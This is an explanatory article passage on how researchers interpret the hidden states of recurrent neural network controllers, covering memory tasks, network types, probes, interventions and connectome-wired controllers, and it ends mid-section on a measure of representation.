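# Interpreting the internal state of recurrent neural network controllers to explain agent behaviour

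## What a recurrent controller is

A recurrent neural network controller is a neural network that picks the actions of an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, and carries an internal state from one moment to the next. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it a recurrent policy. At each moment, it combines the agent's sensor readings with its previous internal state to produce an action and a new internal state. The internal state is a list of numbers, which anyone with a copy of the network can record while the agent acts. Interpreting the controller means using those numbers to explain the agent's behaviour, such as why it turned left at a junction where it had turned right a minute earlier.

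### Why an agent needs memory

The state of an environment is everything about it that affects what can happen next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a policy as a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Most agents don't get the whole state, only an observation, which is the reading from their sensors at one moment. When the observation leaves out part of the state, the environment is partially observable.

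*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the game Battleship in which each observation consists only of whether the last shot hit, so an agent without memory cannot tell which squares it has already fired at.

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, use a case simple enough to calculate. A controller has to push a mass along a line and bring it to rest at zero, but it receives only the mass's position, not its velocity. Call the position x, the velocity v and the push u; at every step x grows by v and v grows by u. The obvious policy without memory is to push against the displacement, u = −kx for some positive k. The mass then swings back and forth, and the swings grow by a factor of √(1 + k) per step. With k = 0.25 that is about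 12 per cent per step, and a smaller k only slows the growth. Pushing against the velocity would damp the swings, and the controller can calculate velocity from two successive positions if it has stored the first. Ger and Barak's network learned in roughly this order. It first pushed against the position, then stopped improving for a while, and stabilised the mass only once it had learned to infer velocity.

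The controller keeps such things in its hidden state, written h, the vector of internal values that it carries forward in time. ("Hidden" means only that these values are neither the network's inputs nor its outputs.) Each step runs

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)),  a(t) = g(h(t+1))

where o(t) is the observation at step t, f is the network's update rule, a(t) is the action, and g is the readout, the last part of the network, which turns the hidden state into an action. In some designs the readout also receives o(t) directly, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write it that way.

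Some other agents have memory because recent inputs are stored and given to them again. Agents that play Atari games often receive the last four screen images stacked together, and a transformer processes a fixed window of past inputs. A recurrent controller doesn't have such a record, so whatever it retains about the past has to fit in h.

### The same observation, different actions

MemoryChain is about the simplest task that requires memory. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave their agents a single bit at the first step, then only zeros for a set number of steps. At the last step the agent had to output the bit, for a reward of +1 if right and −1 if wrong. A controller with no hidden state answers "1" at that step with some probability p, whichever bit it was given. It is right with probability p when the bit was 1 and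 1 − p when the bit was 0. If the two bits are equally likely, it is right half the time whatever p is, so training cannot help. Among the recurrent networks, the GRU, a common type, answered correctly every time at delays of up to 128 steps, and the linear recurrent unit did so at delays of up to 512.

In one episode the agent correctly answers 1, and in another it correctly answers 0. The final observation is zero in both, so the observation alone cannot explain why the answers differ, and the explanation must include h, which is different in the two episodes.

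The T-maze is an older test with the same structure, but in it the agent moves through a corridor. A cue at the start determines which way the agent should turn at the far end. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* describes a version in which all the corridor cells look identical, so the agent must carry log₂ R bits to remember a cue with R possible values. In that 2026 study, the networks that passed a test for sufficient memory carried at least this much information about the cue down the corridor and none after the junction, when the cue was no longer useful. The second finding is more informative, because the test already required a network to hold the cue in the corridor.

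A recurrent network's higher score than a memoryless one does not prove that it uses memory to fill in what the observation lacks. On some simulated walking bodies, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents given only positions beat memoryless agents given the full state, so something other than missing information must have held the memoryless agents back. The difference between the two kinds of controller can also depend on the training objective. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares a recurrent and a non-recurrent controller for a humanoid, and their energy costs on the basic walking task differ by only 3 to 7 per cent. When the researchers added an objective for the style of the motion, the non-recurrent controller got stuck at a rate above 85 per cent under random commands, compared with less than 20 per cent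 for the recurrent one.

### Kinds of recurrent network

Recurrent controller designs differ in the update rule f. The simplest, the vanilla RNN, computes each new hidden value by taking a weighted sum of the old hidden values and the observation, then applying a squashing function such as tanh to keep the result within bounds.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds control over what to keep. For each hidden value, it computes a candidate replacement and a gate z between 0 and 1. The new value is (1 − z) times the old one plus z times the candidate, so the closer z is to 1, the more the candidate replaces the old value. The gate depends on the current observation and the current hidden state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design from 1997, also uses gates to control what it keeps, but it carries two vectors forward: a cell state that accumulates information and an output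 vector computed from the cell state.

A convolutional LSTM arranges these vectors in a grid. It updates each vector from itself and its neighbours, using the same weights at every position, so a position in the hidden state can correspond to a place in the world.

State-space models drop the squashing function from the recurrence, giving h(t+1) = A h(t) + B o(t), where A and B are matrices. In Mamba, the best-known recent example, some of these coefficients depend on the current input. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, point out that for a given input the new hidden state is still a linear function of the old one, which is not true of the GRU or the LSTM. The linear recurrent unit from the MemoryChain experiment is a state-space model with a fixed A. Its memory of a cue fades, and the readout can use only what remains. If a component of h shrinks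 by a factor of 0.99 per step, about 28 per cent of the cue remains after 128 steps and about 0.6 per cent after 512.

The continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN) has no steps at all. Its state changes smoothly, according to one differential equation per unit:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

The state of unit i is yᵢ, and dyᵢ/dt is its rate of change. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the unit responds. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and the sum runs over all units, including i itself. The bias θⱼ shifts the point at which unit j switches on. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a state into an output between 0 and 1, and Iᵢ is external input, for instance from a sensor. The hidden state is the vector of all the y's. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) uses nearly the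 same equation for a small simulated agent whose entire network has fourteen units. A computer simulates such a network in very short steps, so the update again has the form h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)).

### One unit that stores one bit

A single CTRNN unit connected to itself is already a memory. Give it a self-weight of 8 and a bias of −4:

τ dy/dt = −y + 8σ(y − 4) + I

The term −y pulls the state towards zero, and the self-connection pushes it up. With I = 0, the two cancel when y is near 0.17, exactly 4, or near 7.83. These values are fixed points, so a unit that starts at one of them stays there. The middle point is unstable because the push exceeds the pull just above 4, making y rise further, while just below 4 y falls further. The other two points are stable because the unit's output has almost levelled off near them, so a small displacement shrinks away. Left alone, the unit therefore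 ends up near 0.17 if it starts below 4 and near 7.83 if it starts above 4. If the low value represents 0 and the high value represents 1, the unit stores one bit for as long as nothing disturbs it.

An input can set the bit to 1 if it lasts long enough. When the unit starts at 0.17 and receives an input of I = 2, the low and middle resting values disappear, and y rises towards the only one left, near 10. If the input lasts longer than about three time constants, y passes 4, and the unit settles at 7.83 after the input ends. If the input stops after two time constants, y has reached only about 2.6 and falls back to 0.17. An input of −2 erases a 1 in the same way. An agent needs both writing and erasing in the chain of T-mazes from *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where each corridor brings a new cue and the old one is no longer useful.

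Weak inputs do not change the stored bit. As long as I stays between about −1.07 and 1.07, the unit keeps two stable resting values, which shift slightly with I. At I = 0.5, for example, they lie near 0.82 and 8.40, where the output σ(y − 4) is about 0.04 and 0.99. A motor driven by that output would be almost off at the lower value and almost fully on at the higher one, under the same input.

The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so a self-weight of w can make the push grow at most w/4 times as fast as the pull. When w is below 4, the push always grows more slowly than the pull, and the unit has one resting value for each input. It can then hold a fading trace of the past but cannot store a bit indefinitely. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, works out the full map of weights and biases for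 the single unit, and the limits of ±1.07 follow from his formula. In networks with hundreds of units, nobody can solve for the fixed points by hand, so researchers search for them numerically.

### Training, and the loop through the world

A program, not a person, sets the weights of a real controller, usually by evolution or reinforcement learning. In evolution, the program generates many controllers with different weights, lets each one attempt the task, scores the attempts, and makes altered copies of the controllers that scored well. The weights, time constants and biases of Beer's agent all evolved this way. Reinforcement learning usually works on one network. The program records which actions led to more reward and calculates how to change every weight so that those actions become more likely. For a recurrent network, this calculation has to trace each weight's influence back through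 earlier time steps, whereas evolution needs only a score for each controller.

Both methods score only behaviour, so the hidden state can take any form that produces it, and no unit has a preassigned meaning. The recurrent part need not be trained at all. Wang and colleagues froze theirs at its random starting weights, trained only the layers around it, and got perfect recall over 128 steps with the frozen GRU and 256 with the frozen linear unit. Finding information about a past event in h therefore does not show that training put it there.

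Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed, and only the hidden state h changes within an episode. Changes in h alone are enough for a kind of learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL², a scheme in which the weights change slowly over many tasks while the hidden state adapts to the current task within a few episodes.

A controller acts in a closed loop, where its actions change the environment and the environment determines its next observations. In an open loop, the observations are fixed in advance, as with the one-unit memory above, where a person chooses I. If the unit's output can influence I through a body and an environment, the resting values it has in isolation are no longer enough to determine what it will do.

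Ger and Barak compared closed-loop and open-loop training using two identical networks of 100 units with the same starting weights. One learned to control the sliding mass in a closed loop, while the other learned in an open loop, from random inputs, to copy the outputs of a network that could already do the task. Partway through training, the copying network's performance on the real task broke down sharply, though its copying error was still falling slightly, and it recovered only later. Small output errors have little effect when the inputs are fixed, but when the network controls the mass, each error changes the inputs that follow.

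### Where recurrent controllers are in use

Recurrent controllers are common in robots that walk or roll on legs. The two-legged wheeled robot in *RAIWAY* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has no cameras or contact sensors. Its controller combines a GRU with a short window of recent body-sensor readings, and the robot has climbed outdoor stairs with steps 15 cm high. *PolyMorph* (2026) uses one GRU for robots with different bodies. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that recurrence in simulated drug dosing helped a great deal when the controller did not receive the patient's full state, but little when it did. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) used one network with 16 hidden units to fly ten real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The network adjusts to each aircraft in flight without any change to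 its weights. Much of the research on such adaptation within a trial has moved to transformers, however, as *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) notes.

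## What makes a recurrent controller inspectable

A recurrent controller is inspectable if a researcher can record its internal variables while the agent acts, find the ones that matter for a given behaviour, change them, and rerun the agent to see what happens. It is interpretable if a person can say what those variables do. An account of the variables explains the behaviour if it predicts what the agent will do, including after changes that the researcher did not try while developing the account.

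Software makes it easy to record a controller's hidden state, change it and rerun the controller. A researcher can overwrite a single number in the hidden state and restart from the same moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Finding where a memory is stored is harder, because training may spread it across several units. Suppose one unit holds the agent's position plus a remembered cue, and another holds the position minus the cue. The cue can't be read from either unit alone, but it equals half the difference between them. In a network of hundreds of units, recovering the cue can require a weighted sum over all of them.

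Some properties of a controller shorten the search, and researchers have built or chosen controllers for them.

### Few units

With one hidden unit, a single plot can show the whole update rule, using a curve for each possible input to map every old hidden value to the new one. With two units, the plot becomes a field of arrows on a plane. With more than three, no plot can show the whole rule. Simple tasks often need three units or fewer. In the 2021 study *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, three units were enough for gated recurrent networks to reach 99 per cent of their best performance in the simplest environment.

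In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained each network to predict the choices of one animal or person, trial by trial, in reward-learning tasks. In the simplest task, the subject picks one of two actions. One action is rewarded more often, but the reward probabilities occasionally switch without warning. The network, a GRU, receives the last action and its outcome and outputs a probability for each possible next action. Its hidden state is therefore a hypothesis about what information the subject carries from one trial to the next.

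Networks with one to four units predicted animals' choices at least as well as larger networks did. A two-unit network was best for the monkeys, and a four-unit network was best for mice in the most complicated animal task. The small networks also outperformed more than thirty cognitive models, which are theories of learning that researchers wrote by hand. However, the networks had more adjustable parameters, with 40 to 80 in a GRU of one or two units compared with roughly 2 to 10 in the cognitive models.

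Li, Benna and Mattar interpreted a one-unit network by converting its state into a preference, L = log(P(A₁)/P(A₂)), which is zero when the two actions are equally likely. They plotted the change in L on each trial against L. In one monkey's network, an unrewarded trial moved L towards zero. A Bayesian learner that knew the task would instead have treated a missing reward for one action as evidence for the other. The curves were also nonlinear, so the effect of a reward depended on how strong the preference already was.

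In the two-unit network for the same task, the value of an unrewarded action drifted towards the value of the other action, whereas standard theories usually assume a drift towards zero. Suppose the values are 0.8 and 0.4 and the first action keeps failing. If its value drifts towards zero, it eventually falls below 0.4 and the animal should come to prefer the second action. If it drifts towards the other value, it stops at 0.4 and the animal should become indifferent. The researchers added the new rule to an ordinary learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than the same model with the usual rule and nearly as well as the network. The rule counts as an explanation in the sense above because a person can state it in a sentence and it still predicts choices when used outside the network.

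UC San Diego described these networks as "small enough to be understood". That fits the animal results better than the human ones. The networks that best predicted people had 5 to 20 units, but the researchers interpreted ones with only three or four. They summarised these with linear regressions, which miss curves like those in the one-unit plots. Small networks also need a lot of data. They needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the cognitive models, although about 350 were enough for one mouse when the small network learned from a large one trained on all the subjects.

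A larger network can also be inspected this way. Li, Benna and Mattar made the same plot for one trained to earn as much reward as possible in a two-stage task. The plot looked much more like Bayesian inference about which option is currently rewarded than like planning with a learned model of where each action leads, which earlier researchers had inferred from the behaviour of such agents. They could make the plot because the task has two actions and a handful of inputs, so a preference fits on one axis. Even so, the same preference sometimes went with several different changes, which means that the network was also keeping some history that L does not capture.

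### Few dimensions, and the wrong few

A large network may use only a small part of the space available to it. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which recorded hidden states vary most, in order of size, and a plot of the first two or three components is often the first thing a researcher makes. (Where the states form separate clumps, a finite list of states may describe them better, as the section on finite-state machines explains.)

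Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, show how such a plot can miss the output altogether. In their terms, a network's dynamics are aligned if its largest components point along the directions that the readout uses, and oblique if they point mostly elsewhere. For a linear readout with weights w, the output is

z = w · h = ρ ‖w‖ ‖h‖

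where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how nearly they point the same way. The task fixes z. Noise during training keeps ‖h‖ from becoming very small, because the network needs robust internal activity. So if ‖w‖ is large, ρ has to be small. Suppose the output must reach 1 and the hidden state has length 10. Output weights of length 0.1 require ρ = 1, while weights of length 10 require ρ = 0.01.

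In a hypothetical controller with two units, the first unit follows 10 sin t and the second follows 0.1 sin 3t. The readout ignores the first unit and multiplies the second by 10, so the output is sin 3t. The first principal component carries 99.99 per cent of the variance but oscillates at a third of the output's frequency.

Schuessler and colleagues trained networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a pulse at the start. The network with small output weights became aligned, and its two largest components were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is perfect). The network with large output weights became oblique. Its two largest components reconstructed almost nothing (R² = 0.005), and it took eight to get above 0.9. The networks looked alike by the usual measure, the number of dimensions that contain 90 per cent of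 the variance, which was four for the aligned network and five for the oblique one. In the oblique network, the two largest components rotated in the same direction whether the output was clockwise or anticlockwise.

These components still affected the networks' behaviour. When Schuessler and colleagues pushed the hidden state along one of them at a single moment, the rhythm of both networks shifted permanently. A push of the same size along the output weights made the oblique network's output jump a long way and then return to its old course. The large components kept the rhythm going and smaller ones turned it into output, so an explanation of the behaviour needs both.

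Whether a network becomes oblique depends largely on how training begins. Across five tasks, networks that started with large output weights ended up oblique, and standard software sets large output weights by default. Anyone who has the controller also has its readout weights, so they can easily plot the hidden state along those weights too, and count the components needed to reconstruct the action as well as those needed to reconstruct the activity. Intervention results may transfer less easily to controllers, because the rotating networks received no feedback from their output. In a closed loop, a brief jump in the action moves the body and changes the controller's next input.

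### Units that carry one meaning

If a unit always tracks the same thing, a researcher can interpret it without understanding the rest of the network. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, found two such neurons in a controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated 2D runner. One rose and fell with the phases of the stride. The other peaked when a foot came down too early or the body began to flip forward, so monitoring it could warn of a fall.

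They also tried to measure how closely individual neurons correspond to individual situations. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from variables such as joint angles and speeds, and treated each path through the tree as a rule describing a situation. They then calculated how much more information the best neuron gives about a given rule than the next-best neuron. The score is high when each situation has its own neuron and low when several neurons share a situation. Such sharing can make even a small network hard to read.

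On a driving task, the neural circuit policy, a recurrent architecture, scored 0.39, while the best of five alternatives, an LSTM, scored 0.20. For the runner the gap was smaller, 0.22 against 0.19, but the neural circuit policy also needed about four rules per neuron, while the others needed nearly six. The comparison somewhat favours the neural circuit policy because Wang, Xiao and colleagues read only its command neurons, one layer of the network, but read the whole recurrent state of the other designs. The rules also describe one moment at a time, so a unit that holds a cue from ten seconds ago would match nothing in the current joint angles and look meaningless by this method, even if its meaning were simple.

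### Sparse wiring

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) introduces the neural circuit policy, a controller designed to keep a car in its lane. A convolutional network reduces the camera image to 32 numbers, and 19 neurons with 253 connections turn these into a steering command. The 19 neurons consist of 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron, in a layout inspired by the nervous system of a small worm. Signals mostly run forwards through the layers, and recurrent connections among the command neurons provide the network's memory.

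The neurons differ from those of an ordinary CTRNN. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, give the equation for a neuron's state x as

dx/dt = g(e − x) + Σⱼ gⱼ σ(aⱼyⱼ + bⱼ)(eⱼ − x)

The first term pulls x towards a resting value e. Each incoming connection opens by an amount that depends on the sender's activity yⱼ, and pulls x towards its own target eⱼ. The more connections open, the faster x moves, so the neuron's time constant changes with its input. Researchers call these liquid time-constant (LTC) neurons.

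The whole system had 75,000 trainable parameters. Yuan (2020) reported that it was 63 times smaller than the best convolutional network of the time, and that its control part was 970 times sparser than an LSTM's. The LSTM had the lowest error in predicting steering on recorded drives (an open-loop test), but Lechner, Hasani and colleagues found that it did not drive properly once they disturbed the camera input.

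In MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, Hasani said that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. The evidence included maps of how each neuron's activity changes along the road. Farsang and colleagues summarised such maps by the average strength of correlation between a neuron's activity and the road's curvature, and compared this measure across five networks in a driving simulator.

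| Neurons | Wiring | Parameters | Correlation with road (summer / winter) | Crash rate in heavy noise (summer / winter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 LTC | sparse | 1,833 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 11% / 1% |
| 19 LTC | full | 6,365 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 18% / 2% |
| 19 CTRNN | sparse | 482 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 20% / 8% |
| 64 CTRNN | sparse | 1,828 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 5% / 3% |
| 64 CTRNN | full | 8,320 | 0.40 / 0.32 | 68% / 25% |

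Fully connecting LTC neurons did not lower the correlation at all. Sparse wiring helped with ordinary CTRNN neurons, as the two 64-neuron networks show. So sparse wiring can make neurons easier to interpret, but it isn't the only way to do so.

The correlation may also be weak evidence of a neuron's role. The network outputs an estimate of the road's curvature, so any neuron whose activity tracks that output will score well, whether or not it influences the steering. Testing for that influence would require an intervention, such as holding the neuron's activity constant while the car drives.

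Nobody claims to read the system's convolutional network neuron by neuron. That network held more than 97 per cent of the system's parameters, if the 2020 control network had about as many as Farsang and colleagues' version. An account of the 19 neurons begins only after the convolutional network has reduced the image of the road to 32 numbers. The developers found that the kerbside and the horizon mattered most to this network, but that doesn't show what each of the 32 numbers measures.

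### A layout that matches the world

Flies keep track of which way they are facing with a ring of neurons. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and it moves around the ring as the fly turns. In a network like this, a researcher can read the heading from the position of the active patch alone.

In this case the layout is also part of the mechanism. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compared models of the circuit that used the fly's measured wiring with models that used altered wiring. The active patch persisted only with the real layout, no matter how Liu tuned the models' other settings. Convolutional LSTMs have a comparable layout in two dimensions, and the Sokoban-playing network discussed later has readable channels whose positions match squares of the board. A researcher can learn from a layout where something is, but not whether activity there stands for an object, a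 danger or an intended move.

### Fast and slow variables

When some variables change much more slowly than others, a researcher can treat the slow ones as constants while studying the fast ones. For example, if the input changes to two units with time constants of 1 second and 100 seconds, after five seconds the fast unit has moved 99 per cent of the way to its new resting value and the slow unit about 5 per cent. During those five seconds, the fast unit behaves almost like a one-unit network in which the slow unit's value is a fixed parameter.

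A range of speeds is not enough; there has to be a gap. The humanoid controller in Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, has 3,609 internal variables, each with its own update rate α:

h(t+1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α ReLU(W h(t) + B u(t) + b)

Here u(t) is the encoded input, W, B and b are weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rates run from 0.15 to 0.71 at 50 updates a second. Without the recurrent connections, those rates correspond to time constants of about 125 and 16 milliseconds. When the fastest variable has settled, after five of its time constants, the slowest is nearly halfway to its new value. The connections in W could still create slower patterns across many variables, but these would not show up in the individual rates.

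### A humanoid with a fly's labels

Each of those 3,609 variables belongs to a named neuron in a map of a male fly's nervous system. Of these, 1,286 are labelled as descending neurons (which in a fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord), 2,188 as interneurons and 135 as motor neurons. The controller makes a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot walk by using the motor-neuron variables to set targets for 15 of its 29 motorised joints.

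Guan and colleagues tested the controller on seven terrains, at three speeds and three starting angles. To pass, the robot had to stay up for 12 seconds and cover at least 70 per cent of the commanded distance. The controller passed in 61 of the 63 conditions, and a reference controller that also received 187 measurements of the ground's height passed in 62. Sideways drift did not count against a run, and in one successful run the robot ended more than three metres off its line.

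The researchers then set the hidden state to zero before every update. Successes fell from 19 out of 21 to none, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds. Setting the hidden state to zero for a single step changed the most affected joint's target by a median of about 35 degrees.

This shows that the controller depends on its recurrent state, but not what the state is for. As Guan and colleagues point out, the reset removes both the memory and the recurrent computation. The equation also implies that when h(t) is zero, each variable reaches only a fraction α of the value set by the input, so the motor readout receives unusually weak signals. Replacing the state with its average over a normal run would be a fairer test of whether the robot needs to remember anything in particular.

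The controller's diagram includes a branch that processes depth images and passes a "descending" signal to the core, but that signal was exactly zero across all 37,785 updates in the normal runs. In a second set of interventions, changing the depth input or erasing the branch's own memory had no effect on the action at any of 252 sampled moments. The runs used an artificial blank depth image, so real images might have activated the branch. In these tests, however, the controller produced walking from body readings, movement commands and the core's own state. This part of the controller is understood only to the extent that one can correctly predict that deleting the branch would leave the same runs unchanged.

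The labels contributed little to that finding. The input weights connect the encoded body readings to every variable in the core, whatever its label, so the "descending" variables, unlike descending neurons in a fly, are not where commands enter. The available files do not record how the wiring was derived from the fly or which weights training changed, so outsiders cannot check either. Guan and colleagues claim no advantage for biological wiring.

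### Does biological wiring explain anything by itself?

There is some evidence that wiring can organise a controller's activity. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, a 2026 study, a network wired like a fly's brain controls a simulated fly. Its sensory, central and motor neurons show clearly different activity, while a randomly wired network with the same number of neurons and connections shows almost uniform activity. However, the comparison is weak because random wiring also changes how many connections each neuron has, which might alone explain the difference.

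Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, looked at a similar advantage in a recurrent model of the fly's visual system. After five training steps, the network with the real wiring had an error of 0.51 and the one with random wiring had an error of 0.70. But both networks started from weights already trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same random settings, the gap disappeared. Dhiman then used a stricter control that kept each neuron's number of connections the same, and the remaining difference in overall activity disappeared too. I put less weight on this second result, since the control moved at most a third of the connections, and the whole comparison covers only the first ten steps of training.

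*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) describes another conclusion that depended on the control, specifically on how the rewiring treated connections to sensors and motors.

A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines a network's behaviour. As Liu points out, it shows which neurons connect but not how excitable they are, how strong each contact is or how fast the connections change with learning. In a model of the fly's odour-learning circuit, using the real wiring for one part of the circuit gave accuracy 0.09 higher than a shuffled version when Liu tuned each network separately, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies. The model with the real wiring did not learn at all when its mix of active cell types matched the one that brain imaging implies.

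A correct diagram, correct labels and good performance do not always determine a neuron's function. Liu cites a set of fly-vision models by Lappalainen and colleagues. In some of these models, the cell type labelled T4c responded to motion in the opposite direction from T4c in the rest. The two groups had almost the same average task error, 5.297 and 5.316. Someone who inferred the cell's function from its label would be wrong about one group, and would need to record the cell's responses to find out which.

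## Information the state contains and information the agent uses

A recording of a unit's activity shows what the activity varies with, but not whether the agent's behaviour depends on it. For example, a recording can show that the hidden state contains a cue, but it cannot show that the agent turned left because the hidden state contained that cue.

A hidden state can contain information that the agent doesn't use. For example, a controller might have two hidden units that each store the cue from the start of a T-maze as +1 or −1, without affecting each other. The readout multiplies the first unit by 5 and the second by 0, and the agent turns left if the sum is positive. A probe can read the cue perfectly from either unit, but flipping the first unit's sign reverses the turn, while flipping the second's has no effect on behaviour. Researchers therefore use probes to find out what a hidden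 state contains, and interventions such as these sign flips to find out what the agent uses.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a chosen variable from the hidden state. To train one, a researcher runs the agent many times and records the hidden state h at each step, along with the true value y of the variable. A simulator can supply y even if the agent never observes it. The probe's estimate is

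ŷ = w · h + c

and fitting it means finding the weights w and the constant c that make the squared errors smallest. Ridge regression, a common version, also penalises large weights, so that the probe relies less on coincidences in the data. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0.

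The probe has to be simple because a powerful one can compute information that the agent never computes. If a hidden state merely stored the last ten camera images, a large probe could use them to compute the position of every object in view, even if the controller never had.

A probe also needs testing on runs that weren't used to fit it, because a linear probe with 64 hidden values can match 64 arbitrary numbers exactly. Researchers set aside whole runs rather than random time steps. Successive hidden states are often nearly identical, so a test on random time steps would contain near-copies of the training data. Leeftink and colleagues fitted their probes on 80 per cent of the runs and scored them on the rest. They also dropped the first 5 per cent of each run, when the hidden state had only just left its starting value of zero.

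Fitting the same probe to the current observation alone shows how much of the score requires memory. In a T-maze corridor where all the cells look identical, the observation carries no information about the cue, so any information about the cue that the probe finds in h must come from memory. But if the agent keeps to the left wall whenever the cue means left, a distance sensor reveals the cue at every step, and the probe could succeed even if the controller had stored nothing.

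Comparison with an untrained network that has the same design and receives the same observations shows how much of the score is due to training. The untrained network can score surprisingly well, because even an untrained GRU can hold one bit of information for many steps, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment in the first section. A good score from an untrained network does not show whether the trained agent uses the information. Wang and colleagues' agents did use it, because the trained layers around the GRU had learned to read it.

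Some random controls set too low a baseline. In a study of maze-solving policies, Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in the hidden state that correlate most strongly with features of the agent's path. In a trained GRU, more than ten directions had correlations above 0.7. Their control used random vectors, adjusted so that the readout would produce the same actions as the trained agent, and its correlations fell sharply after the third direction. Producing the right actions therefore does not fully explain the match with the path. However, the control drew a new random vector at every step. An untrained GRU moving through the maze would carry traces of earlier observations, and might match the path better than these vectors did.

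### When a probe fails

A low score does not prove that the information is missing. Suppose two units are each 0 or 1 at random, and the variable is 1 when exactly one of them is on. The best linear probe answers 0.5 every time and scores zero, but a controller with one more nonlinear layer after these units could use the variable easily.

A layer can influence a variable that it encodes only weakly. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, trained recurrent networks to move a simulated rat through four tasks, such as jumping over gaps and collecting orbs in a maze. They checked whether moments with similar network activity also had similar movements or forces. By this measure, even the layers closest to the motors did not strongly encode the forces, although those layers produce the commands that generate them.

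Sometimes the state may no longer contain the information. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) describes a GRU that fully compensates for its own actions when it makes predictions. Training can make its hidden state show whether it is acting now. Once the action stops, however, a linear probe cannot reliably detect that the network was acting a moment ago, even after extra training to make the hidden state retain this. Making the actions 1.5 times stronger raised the probe's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The paper attributes this to decay in the trace of past actions. If that is right, the network compensates without a lasting record of having acted, and it would be a mistake to infer such a record from its behaviour.

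### Belief states

A researcher has to choose what to probe for. Theory suggests one candidate, the belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden condition of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done. After an action a and a new observation o′, the belief b changes to

b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

T is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

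For example, a reward lies on the left or the right, and switches sides with probability 0.1 at each step. Each observation points to the correct side with probability 0.8. If the agent starts with no information and the first observation points left, its belief that the reward is on the left is 0.8. The possible switch lowers this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second observation pointing left raises it to 0.92, while one pointing right lowers it to 0.42. The agent can now forget both observations, because this number contains all their information about where the reward is. In general, an agent that acts on the belief state can do as well as one that remembers its whole history.

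A recurrent controller also updates its memory from the previous memory, the last action and the new observation, so it might learn something like this rule. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested this in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, using T-mazes and a simulated mountain hike. They knew the rules of these environments, so they could calculate or approximate the true belief. They trained several types of recurrent network to predict future reward. During training, they estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which measures any statistical dependence, linear or not.

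The mutual information rose as the networks learned, and agents whose networks reached higher values earned more reward. But it fell for parts of the world that made no difference to the best action, whereas a network that simply became better at remembering everything would have gained information about those parts too.

Both trends call for some caution. The histories came from the agent's own policy, which changed during training, so the later estimates may reflect different beliefs as well as changes in how the agent encoded them. The estimate is also a lower bound found by a second neural network, so it could fall because the information became harder for that network to extract.

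### Information beyond the sensors

The current-observation control can be part of the measure itself. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, define a quantity R as the information that an agent's internal state carries about the world beyond what its sensors show:

R = H(E : M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

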